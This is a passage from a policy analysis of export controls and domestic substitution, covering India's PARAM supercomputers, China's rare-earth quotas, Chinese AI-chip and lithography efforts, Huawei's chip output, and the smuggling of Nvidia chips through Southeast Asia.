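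The model's biggest gap is the time it takes to build a new industry, which Clayton and colleagues leave to later research. They look at the medium run, in which firms can switch suppliers after a cut-off but cannot build a new industry. In their model, a government chooses to develop a domestic substitute and has it ready when the threat arrives, but ASML's EUV machines took decades to develop. A country that starts today will depend on foreign suppliers for most of that period and has every reason to comply while it builds, so its compliance would not show that it had accepted the rules.

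### India's PARAM computers

In the mid-1980s India wanted to buy an American supercomputer to forecast the weather. The US government controlled exports by Cray Research, the leading maker, because the same machines could help design nuclear weapons and missiles. *Supercomputing in India*, a presentation by C-DAC, the Indian state body that later built the substitute, says the sale was denied. Other accounts describe long negotiations over safeguards, from which India withdrew because it did not want to give up control over how it used the machine. If so, India was rejecting conditional access as well as reacting to a refusal.

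The government set up C-DAC, the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing, in 1988. Its target was a machine with a peak speed of more than a billion operations a second. C-DAC delivered the PARAM 8000 in the summer of 1991, after, by its own count, 300 person-years of work. *Delayed delivery obsoleted SN1205 before delivery* (2021), a page on a Cray history website, puts the budget at $10 million, which was also the price of the Cray.

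C-DAC could work so quickly because it used a different design from Cray's. A Cray of that period had a few very fast, specially designed processors. The PARAM 8000 divided each problem among many cheaper processors working in parallel. C-DAC could buy these from Inmos, a British company, so India's replacement for the American computer still depended on foreign chips.

How good the substitute was depended on the task. According to the Cray history page, a later PARAM was 28 times as powerful as the Cray that India had agreed to buy. This probably compares peak speeds, which overstate how fast a parallel machine runs many programs. If a tenth of a program must run one step at a time, even a thousand processors can run it only about ten times as fast as one. The comparison is also with an old Cray, and the company had since released better machines. The same page places India's success at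 the less powerful end of the market.

Down To Earth's *Fray over Cray* reported later in the 1990s that C-DAC had sold 30 PARAM computers since 1991, four of them abroad. Lisa Kjaer, who directed Cray's international trade affairs in Washington, said the US government had "essentially created competition for Cray". She still thought Cray's product was better, but not by enough to overcome India's anger at the restrictions.

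The lost sales mattered less than the effect on the laboratories that most worried Washington. The United States had barred the use of Cray machines for space and nuclear research. According to Down To Earth, India's main nuclear research centre and a defence research body responded by developing their own supercomputers for strategic work. The restriction was meant to keep computing power from these users, but it gave them a reason to build machines that American inspectors could not check. It may have delayed some work, because the laboratories had to spend time and money on machines that were probably worse than a Cray, but it did not keep them from having supercomputers.

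The United States kept its lead. India Environment Portal's *Fray over Cray* says that Cray was back in the Indian market with much more advanced models seven years after the denial. By then, about a dozen Indian institutions were building their own machines, and C-DAC's director, V. P. Bhatkar, suspected that the Americans wanted both to make money and to stop a local industry from developing. Whether or not he was right about their motives, Clayton and colleagues would expect a supplier to offer cheap, attractive exports if it wanted to weaken a domestic alternative.

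India did not ban Crays either, so the case fits the general version of the model better than the complete decoupling of Proposition 4. India also never became independent in computing. PARAM Siddhi-AI, a more recent machine in the series, ranked 163rd in the world in 2022 and uses Nvidia processors.

The case is good evidence that a ban on a finished product produces substitutes quickly when the parts are on sale elsewhere. It is much weaker evidence about a ban that also covers the parts and the machines that make them. India needed only about three years and $10 million because it could buy British chips. A country trying to replace an Nvidia chip today would need a fab, high-bandwidth memory and lithography machines, and the supplier states control all three.

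### China's rare-earth restrictions of 2010

*Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues, 2025) puts China's share of rare-earth mining at 98% in 2009, up from 27% in 1990. Producers elsewhere had closed because Chinese mines were cheaper and faced looser environmental rules. The metals are fairly common, but separating them is difficult and toxic work that rich countries had been willing to leave to others.

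In July 2010 China cut its rare-earth export quota for the second half of the year by 72%, which reduced the total for the year by about 40%, to roughly 30,000 tonnes. On 7 September a Chinese trawler collided with Japanese coast guard boats near islands that both countries claim, and Japan arrested the captain. Reports that China had stopped rare-earth shipments to Japan appeared on 23 September. Within days Japan released the captain without charge.

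It is not certain that the Chinese government ordered an embargo, although people usually describe the episode as one. China denied it. Ifri's *Spat in the East China Sea Offers Lesson on Raw Material Dependence* (2010) noted that Japanese officials played the matter down and that shipping delays were common anyway. But Physics Today's *Trade officials consider how to react to China's rare-earth policy* (2010) reported that Hitachi, Sony and other companies had received nothing for three weeks. Because nobody acknowledged the embargo or put it on paper, Japan had trouble challenging it at the WTO. The quota cut, which affected every foreign buyer and came two months before the collision, is much better documented.

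Prices rose about tenfold for some rare earths and 45-fold for cerium, peaked in 2011 and stayed above their old level for several years. Buyers reacted mainly by using less. Seaman (2012) reports that Japan imported 28,500 tonnes in 2010 and 6,100 in the first half of 2012. Annualizing the 2012 figure gives a fall of 57%, although Seaman's own figure is 67%. He attributes much of the fall to a weak economy and the March 2011 earthquake and tsunami, and the rest to more efficient use, recycling and substitutes.

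Alfaro and colleagues looked for the same response across the world. They collected about 30,000 patents that mention rare earths and used a language model to pick out those that help manufacturers use less of the metals or replace them. They compared industries that depend heavily on rare earths with industries that don't. Patenting of this kind surged outside China, growing faster than patenting in general. NDTV's *Harvard study says China's rare earth restrictions drive innovation abroad* reports that, in an early version of the paper, the most exposed industries built up a 7.4% larger stock of rare-earth patents.

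Their explanation is that rare earths are hard to replace. A manufacturer that can easily switch to another material does so when the price rises and has little need for research, while one that cannot switch gets a large return from any invention that lets it make more from each gram. The formula from Clayton and colleagues leaves this out because it treats *s* as fixed, whereas the rare-earth shortage gave companies a reason to change how much of the input they needed.

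The industries that China's policy should have hurt did slightly better than others. In manufacturing industries outside China that were one standard deviation more sensitive to rare earths, exports grew an extra 0.35 percentage points a year between 2010 and 2018, compared with the years before. That adds up to only about 3% over eight years, and because it compares industries, it does not show that the shortage made any country richer. But similar industries inside China, which had plenty of rare earths, showed no such extra growth. In a simulation of world trade, Alfaro and colleagues find that innovation cancelled almost all of the losses the restrictions would otherwise have caused abroad.

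Some of the substitutes were clearly worse. An electric car motor that uses magnets made without rare earths is about 30% heavier. In *Rare Earth Elements and National Security*, Gholz gives further reasons why the alleged embargo did so little harm to Japan and the United States, including administrative difficulties, openings for new supply and quick adjustments in the market.

New supply came much more slowly than ways of using less. The Australian company Lynas began processing in Malaysia in 2013, but Malaysia's government had approved the project in 2007, so it was not a response to the restrictions. The Mountain Pass mine in California restarted, closed when its owner went bankrupt, and reopened under a new company. By 2020 it supplied about 15% of the world's rare-earth oxide, according to *Systemic Trade Risk Suppresses Comparative Advantage in Rare Earth Dependent Industries* (2025),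 but sent most of its concentrate to China for processing.

China therefore lost much of its power over mining but kept most of its power over refining. Its share of mining has fallen from 98% to about 60%, while its share of processing is still around 90%. Under the formula with s = 2, a complete Chinese cut-off would once have multiplied the price of mined material by 50 and would now multiply it by 2.5. It would still multiply the price of processed material by 10. Manufacturers need processed material, so the second mine matters less to them than a second refinery would.

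The pressure had mixed success in winning political concessions. If China did impose an embargo, this may have got its captain released sooner. China gained nothing on the islands, some of which the Japanese government bought from their private owner in 2012.

In AI, the closest parallel to the rare-earth patents is better algorithms, and scarcity probably encourages work on them in China. But a carmaker needs only a certain number of magnets, whereas AI developers have wanted more chips even as their algorithms became more efficient. Efficiency is therefore a weaker defence against a chip ban than it was against a rare-earth quota, at least for a country that wants to keep up with the frontier of AI.

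The years after the restrictions also fit Proposition 5 well. The United States, with support from Japan and the EU, brought a WTO case against China in 2012 and won in 2014, and China removed its quotas in 2015. Cheap Chinese material was available again, and most buyers stopped paying for alternatives. The WTO had forced China into the kind of restraint that Clayton and colleagues think a dominant supplier should choose for itself, and this restraint helped preserve China's position. Foreign manufacturers still depended on Chinese material in April 2025, so the restrictions that month hurt them quickly.

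## How far export controls have pushed China to make its own AI chips

Clayton and colleagues predict that countries will build up their own industries before a supplier can make further threats. China has more reason to do this than any other country, and it has the money to try. How much the export controls have contributed to this effort is a separate question from whether it is succeeding, and it is harder to answer because China wanted its own chip industry long before anyone refused to sell it chips.

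### An effort that began in 2002

Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) opened in 2002 to build DUV lithography machines under a state research programme. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* reports that SMEE fell well short of its goal and that the government tried again with a new programme in 2008. In 2014 the government set up the first Big Fund, a national fund for investing in chips, and in 2015 its Made in China 2025 plan made EUV machines a goal. The Dutch government did not block an EUV sale to China until 2019.

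The ambition therefore predates the controls, but the earlier programmes had very few customers. SMEE earned about $50 million from one DUV model in the early 2010s and then dropped it for lack of interest. It built a prototype of a better machine in 2011 but has sold almost none. In 2023 a Chinese executive told the Financial Times that "no chip manufacturer has ever dared to activate such a machine". Chinese fabs could buy from ASML, whose machines produced more wafers and more working chips.

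The lack of customers also held back the technology. Engineers improve a lithography machine by running it in a working factory, finding out why wafers fail and fixing the cause. ASML did this for years with TSMC, while SMEE had no comparable partner.

### What changed after 2019

Huawei lost access to TSMC's factories in September 2020 and began to support Chinese toolmakers. SiCarrier, a toolmaker spun out of Huawei, started in 2021, and its lithography subsidiary Yuliangsheng followed in 2022. The Big Fund is now looking to invest $48 billion in its third phase, which explicitly targets lithography. In August 2023 two state-owned shareholders set up another lithography company, Aishengna, with 7 billion yuan ($1.0 billion) in capital, according to Potkin's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says*.

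Chinese chipmakers have also turned towards domestic tools. The memory maker YMTC got about half its equipment from American suppliers before the United States restricted the company in 2022. It is now moving towards fabs with mostly Chinese tools, according to TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). Chinese makers of etching, deposition and cleaning tools have had very strong sales. Goldman Sachs expects spending on fab equipment in China to rise from about $44 billion in 2026 to $61 billion in 2028.

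SMIC has gained customers who can no longer use TSMC. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that SMIC ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter, nearly tripled its profit and told customers to expect "fairer pricing", meaning higher prices. Its revenue rose again in the third quarter, to $3.19 billion, 90.8% of it from China, according to *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. Memory makers and TSMC have had record sales in the same period without help from sanctions, so the worldwide AI boom must account for part of SMIC's growth.

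A better test of the controls would compare Chinese firms on the American blacklist with similar firms that are not on it, before and after the listing. Even that comparison would be hard to interpret, because Washington tends to restrict the most advanced firms and Beijing gives many of the same firms the most help. A restricted firm that spends more on research may therefore be responding to a subsidy. Unrestricted firms may also start buying Chinese tools for fear of being listed next, which would make the comparison understate the controls' effect. YMTC's change of suppliers is striking, but YMTC is only one firm, and Chinese tools were improving anyway when it switched.

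State money and research programmes existed before the controls, but large orders from leading Chinese chipmakers mostly came afterwards.

### Beijing's own limits on Nvidia

Chinese companies have also moved orders for AI chips to Huawei. Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI processors in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, on orders from Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and others, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). American controls are only part of the reason, because the US government has allowed some sales of Nvidia's H200 to China since December 2025.

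EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) describes licensing records that a US House committee released in November. American companies had applied to sell 3.4 million chips to China. Between December 2025 and May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security approved more than 879,000, including 75,000 Nvidia chips each for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. In May the bureau still listed the approved chips as not shipped, and Nvidia later said it had stopped shipping H200s to China.

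The records don't include a reason. American conditions, such as independent testing in the United States, may have delayed or discouraged some sales. But Beijing has discouraged purchases. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 study of American technology controls, describes Beijing as trying to forgo American chips to become self-reliant.

If so, Beijing is giving up a lot of computing power. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so the approved chips would have supplied at least as much computing power as Huawei's estimated output for 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. A government that only wanted as much AI compute as possible this year would have urged its companies to buy the chips. Beijing's behaviour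 is closer to the policy in Clayton and colleagues' basic model, where a government turns away a better foreign product so that its own industry gets the orders.

### Fear of being cut off, and what consent would change

Chinese companies' behaviour fits a practical motive better than the common explanation that China's programme is a reaction to humiliation. It can make sense for them to buy a worse machine if Washington might stop ASML from servicing the better one. Sanne van der Lugt, a researcher affiliated with the Leiden Asia Center in the Netherlands, said that American controls had "successfully created a business case for Chinese lithography" (Sterling, *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze*). She added that Chinese firms already doubt they can rely on Dutch technology in the long run.

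Chinese companies have mostly acted as if they fear an interruption in supply, buying foreign products while they can and developing a second source. A resentful company might refuse foreign products on principle, but Chinese companies still buy large numbers of ASML's older DUV machines, and Epoch AI finds that Chinese AI developers still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them. The government's motives are harder to infer. It wanted a chip industry when its companies could buy almost anything, so neither fear nor resentment of these controls can explain why the programme began.

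If China had helped write the rules and agreed to them, that might have reduced any resentment. It would have reduced the fear of being cut off only if Chinese companies believed that supplies would continue as long as China complied, and Washington's reversals on the H20 would have made that hard to believe. With a guarantee they trusted, Chinese fabs would probably have kept buying from ASML, as they did throughout SMEE's first two decades, though the state would probably have kept funding SMEE anyway. Consent could therefore have removed much of the commercial demand for Chinese tools but little of the political demand. It is also hard to imagine China signing any agreement that banned it from buying EUV machines.

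### SMIC's advanced lines

SMIC makes China's most advanced processors with immersion DUV machines. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively estimated SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, and forecast 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) calls this capacity a more immediate limit on China's AI chips than the ability to design them.

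SMIC's best process in mass production, called N+3, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. The TSMC process behind Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits about 224 million. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to increase density by only about 20%, and expects TSMC to keep a roughly twofold lead until 2030. Lee (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, reports that a teardown of a Huawei phone processor also found continued progress in density but a significant gap in efficiency. SMIC has also attempted a 5 nm process but apparently can't yet get a viable yield from it, according to AI Futures Project.

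Huawei's designs offer a clue about SMIC's yield at 7 nm. Huawei's leading chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, combined two pieces of silicon of about 665 square millimetres each, while its replacement, the Ascend 950, uses two of about 400. Epoch AI thinks the likely reason is that TSMC made many of the older pieces, while SMIC has to make most of the new ones. If SMIC had 0.2 fatal defects per square centimetre, the yield formula gives 26% working pieces at the larger size and 45% at the smaller. SMIC's real defect rate could be much higher or lower.

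Huawei's main shortage is memory, and even a poor yield would not explain why it makes so few AI chips. A wafer has room for about 140 of the smaller dies, and each Ascend uses two. If 45% of the dies work, a wafer supplies about 31 Ascends, and making 1.5 million Ascends a year takes about 4,000 wafers a month. If only 15% work, it takes about 12,000 wafers a month, which is a fifth of SMIC's forecast capacity for 2026. Phone chips and about a dozen rival designers need the same production lines, so smaller companies may well be short of wafers.

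### Where Huawei gets its memory

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. It reached the second figure by working out how many chips each source of memory could support:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | slower memory, probably from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
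| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM from CXMT and a smaller firm, XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | smuggled foreign HBM |

Only 16% of these chips use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Huawei designed the 950PR for the stage of inference in which a model processes the user's prompt. Like training, this stage reuses each weight many times, so slow memory matters less.

The 2025 chips relied even more on foreign parts. A teardown of the 910C found processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Chinese firms had collected more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before the United States restricted it in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out this year. Some of the apparent growth in China's chip industry therefore came from Huawei using up foreign parts.

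Huawei's 1.5 million chips have the combined arithmetic speed of about 880,000 H100s. That is less than 4% of Nvidia's output for the year, which is equivalent to about 23 million H100s. Huawei makes a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each is much slower. The Ascend 950 has about half the speed of the H100, which Nvidia released in 2022.

CXMT is expanding quickly. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's estimates, in which CXMT devoted 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025 and will devote 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch AI then separates Nvidia's lead over a Huawei that uses only Chinese HBM into two parts:

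Nvidia's lead = ratio of usable HBM × ratio of computing power per gigabyte of HBM

Nvidia's output is roughly 200 times Huawei's in 2026 (about 73 × 2.7) and roughly 100 times in 2028 (about 11 × 9). China gets much closer on memory, but Nvidia improves its processors so fast that Huawei's 2028 output is still only about 1% of Nvidia's, or just under a million H100-equivalents.

That 1% leaves out chips with slower memory, which China can also make itself. This year's 950PRs, which use such memory, are equivalent to 375,000 H100s, at half an H100 each. That is about three times the total for chips with Chinese HBM. Including the 950PRs raises the share of Nvidia's 2026 output that Huawei could match with Chinese memory from about 0.5% to about 2%. Huawei's plans to 2029 don't include more chips of this kind, but it could change them if HBM stays scarce.

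Epoch AI also considered an optimistic case for 2030, in which China has 18 times as much wafer capacity for HBM as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then make the equivalent of 12–18 million H100s, only 12–18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. Huawei has since announced that its Ascend 960DT will be ready in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule (Ma, 2026, *China's chip push gains momentum*). The earlier launch improves each chip but doesn't increase the supply of HBM.

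These comparisons matter most to someone who wants China to stay behind. Huawei already makes too many chips for anyone hoping to keep China from training a powerful model at all. A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 32,000 H100s for 90 days, so the chips Huawei makes in a year could, on paper, do more than 25 such runs at once. In practice, Chinese companies also need chips to serve users, and Huawei's software wastes more of its chips' speed than Nvidia's does. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, once tried to train a model on Ascend chips and went back to Nvidia, even though Huawei had sent engineers to help. According to Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center* (2026), DeepSeek now plans a data centre with at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs, half of all the 950DTs in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026.

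### The Horinger data centre

Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest Chinese sites that use the company's chips. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, written for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the site's computing power from satellite photographs. They counted and measured the cooling units on each building, because nearly all the electricity chips use becomes heat that the cooling must remove. Four buildings had enough cooling for powerful AI chips, with room for 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Moving fans and what looked like water vapour suggested that three of the four were running.

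They then used estimates of Huawei's sales to work out which chips the company could have installed by the time each building opened. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s (90% confidence interval: 36,000 to 141,000). The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power.

Horinger shows that China can build large AI data centres quickly. The site had the equivalent of 19,000 H100s in June 2025 and more than four times that by August 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). Horinger is weaker evidence that China can fill such data centres with its own chips, because it runs mostly on the 910C, the model in which the teardown found Taiwanese and South Korean parts. It also uses about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, compared with roughly 1.25 for real H100s.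 The extra power use raises costs but does little to limit growth, because China has plenty of electricity.

Other Chinese sites may soon be much bigger. A campus at Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, already has the equivalent of 123,000 H100s and could have 388,000 by the third quarter of 2027, according to Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026).

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that about 10% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 went to China, including chips it made itself, and 72% went to the United States. Smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's total through 2025. China's share of the world's compute is therefore much larger than its share of production.

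### Chinese lithography machines

In December 2025 Reuters reported that China had built a prototype EUV machine, as summarised in TrendForce's *China Reportedly Builds EUV Prototype Using Older ASML Components, Eyes 2028 Chipmaking* (2025). The machine was complete in early 2025, fills almost an entire factory floor and can produce EUV light, but had not yet made a working chip. Former ASML engineers worked on it under false names, and people close to the project said it would have been nearly impossible without them. China had been recruiting such experts since 2019 with signing bonuses of up to $700,000. Huawei coordinates a network of companies and institutes with thousands of engineers.

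The prototype contains parts from old ASML equipment and from the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon. The team has struggled most with the optics, because it cannot get mirrors like the ones Zeiss makes for ASML. The government wants the prototype to produce working chips by 2028, though people involved thought 2030 was more realistic.

Immersion DUV is further along. In July 2026 Reuters reported that Aishengna had started production, with engineers from SMEE and Yuliangsheng. Aishengna plans to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027 for SMIC and other Chinese chipmakers. ASML shipped 131 in 2025. Potkin's source said that Aishengna's machine needs more testing and is far from matching ASML's. JPMorgan analysts similarly said that a few machines are not proof of the reliability a factory needs over thousands of wafers. ASML's shares still fell by about 10% in two days.

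### When China might have its own machines

Forecasts of Chinese lithography often disagree because they are about different events. A machine can produce EUV light many years before a factory can use the machine profitably. AI Futures Project therefore forecasts when Chinese machines will be in large-scale commercial use, both immersion DUV machines for 7 nm chips and EUV machines for 5 nm chips. It uses ASML's history as a guide.

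The industry method starts from the date when China began and adds the time the rest of the world took. DUV took 30 years from the first research machine in 1988 to TSMC's 7 nm production in 2018, or 27 years from ASML's first DUV machine. EUV took 23 years, from an American research consortium in 1997 to TSMC's 5 nm production in 2020.

The product method matches China's best current lithography machine to an older ASML machine, then adds the time ASML took to advance from there. AI Futures Project compares Yuliangsheng's 2025 DUV prototype with ASML's machines from about 2007, and China's EUV prototype with demonstration machines that ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008.

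| Method | Immersion DUV for 7 nm | EUV for 5 nm |
|---|---|---|
| Industry, early | 2002 + 30 = 2032 | 2015 + 23 = 2038 |
| Industry, late | 2011 + 27 = 2038 | 2021 + 23 = 2044 |
| Product, early | 2025 + 8 = 2033 | 2025 + 12 = 2037 |
| Product, late | 2025 + 11 = 2036 | 2025 + 14 = 2039 |

The DUV dates centre on about 2035. For EUV, AI Futures Project recommends that forecasters start from the late 2030s and then adjust.

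All these numbers are based on one company's experience and on judgements about when China "began" and which old machine its prototype resembles. China could be faster because it knows which approaches worked. ASML tried xenon as the source of its EUV light before it settled on tin, and China can skip that step. It can also hire ASML's staff, steal its secrets and take apart the machines it owns. AI could speed up the software and simulation work, though AI Futures Project is very uncertain by how much. But China's suppliers have much less experience than Zeiss and Trumpf. Chinese firms have less than 1% of the market even for DUV photoresist, and have barely started on EUV photoresist.

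Aishengna's production is a small reason to move the DUV dates earlier. AI Futures Project had expected a Chinese machine in 2027 that resembled one ASML sold in 2009. If the 2026 machines are already as good as that ASML model, the product method gives 2032–2035 instead of 2033–2036.

Analysts at the bank UBS are more optimistic about DUV. In September 2026 they forecast that China would reach high-volume production with its own immersion machines in two to five years, or 2028–2031, but would be unlikely to have EUV machines within a decade. They based this on patents for light sources and lasers, according to TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*, and judged China to be about where ASML was in 2004. ASML took another 15 years to mass-produce EUV machines. At the same pace, China would do so in about 2041. But patents on light sources are weak evidence of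 progress on mirrors, which seem to be China's weakest point.

UBS and AI Futures Project disagree less about DUV than their dates suggest, because they are forecasting different milestones. A Chinese machine that made 28 nm chips in volume could satisfy UBS's forecast, while AI Futures Project's forecast requires one that makes 7 nm chips. The milestone also matters in the forecast of Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis. In March 2026 he predicted entirely Chinese DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030. ASML had EUV machines that fit that description from 2006 to 2019, so Patel could be right about EUV and China could still have to wait until the late 2030s for useful ones. Ahn Jin-ho, a materials scientist at Hanyang University in South Korea, thinks a one-off demonstration is possible but doubts that China can build a machine for high-volume manufacturing within ten years,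 according to The Star's *China's EUV goals not likely this decade* (2026).

Useful Chinese-made DUV machines will therefore probably arrive in the early 2030s, perhaps sooner for less demanding chips. Any forecast of commercial EUV production in China before about 2035 is doubtful.

### More demand for worse equipment

Export controls give Chinese toolmakers customers, but they also deny both much of what they need to improve. Lithography engineers at Aishengna can now learn in SMIC's factories, which SMEE's engineers could not, but they are learning more slowly than ASML's did with TSMC. SMIC cannot buy the best etching and measuring tools, so it may be harder to tell whether the lithography machine caused a defect in a wafer.

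The balance differs between chips and tools. Huawei can already sell every AI chip it makes, and Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that it has put off selling them abroad. Blocking another Nvidia chip therefore gives Huawei a customer it can't yet serve. For now, most H200s sold to China would add to the country's computing power without replacing a Huawei chip. Over several years, blocking Nvidia's chips could help Chinese chipmakers more, because high prices and full order books encourage CXMT and SMIC to expand, and developers who have to use Ascend chips help Huawei fix its software.

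A Chinese DUV machine, by contrast, competes directly with one from ASML. Chinese fabs can still buy some immersion models, and ASML expects about €9 billion in revenue from China this year. Ending those sales would immediately push fabs towards Aishengna, which could supply only a few machines. Before the controls, Chinese fabs ignored domestic lithography machines for nearly two decades, which suggests that restrictions on tools created much of the demand for them. AI Futures Project still thinks an ASML machine is by far the better purchase for any Chinese firm that can get one.

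Rhodium Group's scenarios help to show what is at stake. They compare the computing power installed in the United States with everything available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad. In one scenario Washington strikes deals with Beijing and lets Chinese firms rent American compute. In the other it cancels H200 licences and cracks down on smuggling and remote access. By 2030 the American lead is:

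| American policy | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Deals with Beijing | 5-fold | 3-fold |
| Strict controls | 17-fold | 5-fold |

Strict controls produce a larger lead in both columns. But Rhodium Group varies American policy and Chinese production separately, while the argument about substitutes is that American policy affects Chinese production. If strict controls caused Chinese production to grow quickly, the United States would have a fivefold lead, the same as if it had made deals and Chinese production had grown slowly. Opponents of tighter controls, including Jensen Huang, argue that such controls would speed up China's self-reliance.

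Strict controls would leave China with as much computing power as looser chip sales only if they caused the whole difference between slow and fast growth in its chip production, which seems unlikely. Beijing is already discouraging purchases of American chips that Washington has approved, so it would probably keep supporting its own industry under either policy. China's production also depends on equipment and memory that looser chip sales would not provide. Controls have probably made China's chip industry larger but left the country with less computing power than it could have bought. The loss of computing power is much larger than the gain from domestic production today and, based on Epoch AI's figures, should remain so until at least 2030.

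## How third countries can strengthen or weaken chip controls

Chinese companies still rely heavily on American AI chips bought by others because China makes so few of its own. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. Many of these chips pass through or stay in Southeast Asia. Malaysia and Thailand cannot make advanced AI chips, but their governments can police what leaves their ports, check who rents data centres in their countries, and choose whether to buy from Nvidia or Huawei.

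### How many chips reach China

Nobody keeps a record of smuggled chips, so estimates start from cases that prosecutors and journalists have uncovered. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) lists twelve cases, involving about 157,000 chips with the computing power of roughly 282,000 H100s. Most of the allegations have not been proven in court.

Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how many AI chips have been smuggled into China. The diversion estimate starts with the known cases, discounts them for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, and then scales up for undetected smuggling, assuming that investigators find about a quarter of the trade (with a plausible range of 10–80%). The result is about 530,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025. The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the amount each one sells, which gives about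 700,000. Combining the two gives 660,000, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, smuggled chips would make up most of China's AI compute.

Other estimates are of a similar size. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) estimated around 140,000 chips for 2024, and ChinaTalk later extended that work and estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 together. The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI used part of the CNAS method.

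In *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) give a higher figure. They say their data show that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. At about 1.25 kilowatts per H100, that would be the equivalent of 1.2 million H100s, or more if many of the chips are newer models that do more work per watt. Their figure may also include chips that arrived in 2026, which Epoch AI's does not.

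Nvidia has called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. In Epoch AI's central estimate, smuggled chips make up about 3% of the world's AI compute. That may well look small to a company that sells worldwide, but the same chips make up about a third of China's AI compute.

Two cases account for almost 90% of the computing power in Epoch AI's list. One involves servers from the American company Supermicro, and the other involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Large cases are easier to notice, so the real trade is probably less concentrated than this. But if a few big buyers dominate it, a host government could achieve a lot by watching a handful of companies.

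The Megaspeed case also shows how uncertain these numbers are. The company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and Nvidia could not find about 50,000 of them in an audit in late 2025. Nvidia later said it had located "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. If Nvidia is right, the computing power in Epoch AI's known cases falls by about 40%.

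### What transit countries can police

American law requires a licence to re-export a restricted chip from Malaysia to China, but customs officers in Malaysia enforce Malaysian law. If local law doesn't cover the shipment, they may have no grounds to stop it.

Singapore's government has said it has no legal duty to enforce another country's unilateral export controls. In February 2025, its prosecutors charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading suppliers about who would receive servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. Fraud law helps enforce chip controls only when someone has lied to a supplier, and prosecutors usually learn of the lie after the servers have gone.

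Since July 2025, Malaysia has required anyone who exports American AI chips from the country, or ships them through it, to get a permit and notify the authorities 30 days ahead. A re-export that breaks American rules can therefore break Malaysian law too.

Permits don't help much if officials don't know who has the chips. On 1 December 2026 Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that he had asked Washington for the names of the companies importing Nvidia's AI chips, because Malaysia could not enforce the rules without them. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reports that regulators and customs officials lack complete records of Nvidia's local customers, and that a list would let them track shipments in a public registry. Malaysia is willing to help, at least in public, but Nvidia and its distributors have the information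 it needs.

Trade statistics suggest that Malaysian customs has missed many servers bound for China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared the two countries' records for 2024–25. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Some of the $3.2 billion gap could have an innocent cause. Countries often record imports by where the goods were made and exports by where they go next, so a Malaysian-made server shipped through Hong Kong could be recorded as a Chinese import from Malaysia but a Malaysian export to Hong Kong. But the gap is very large, and it involves the same product and route as the smuggling that investigators have alleged.

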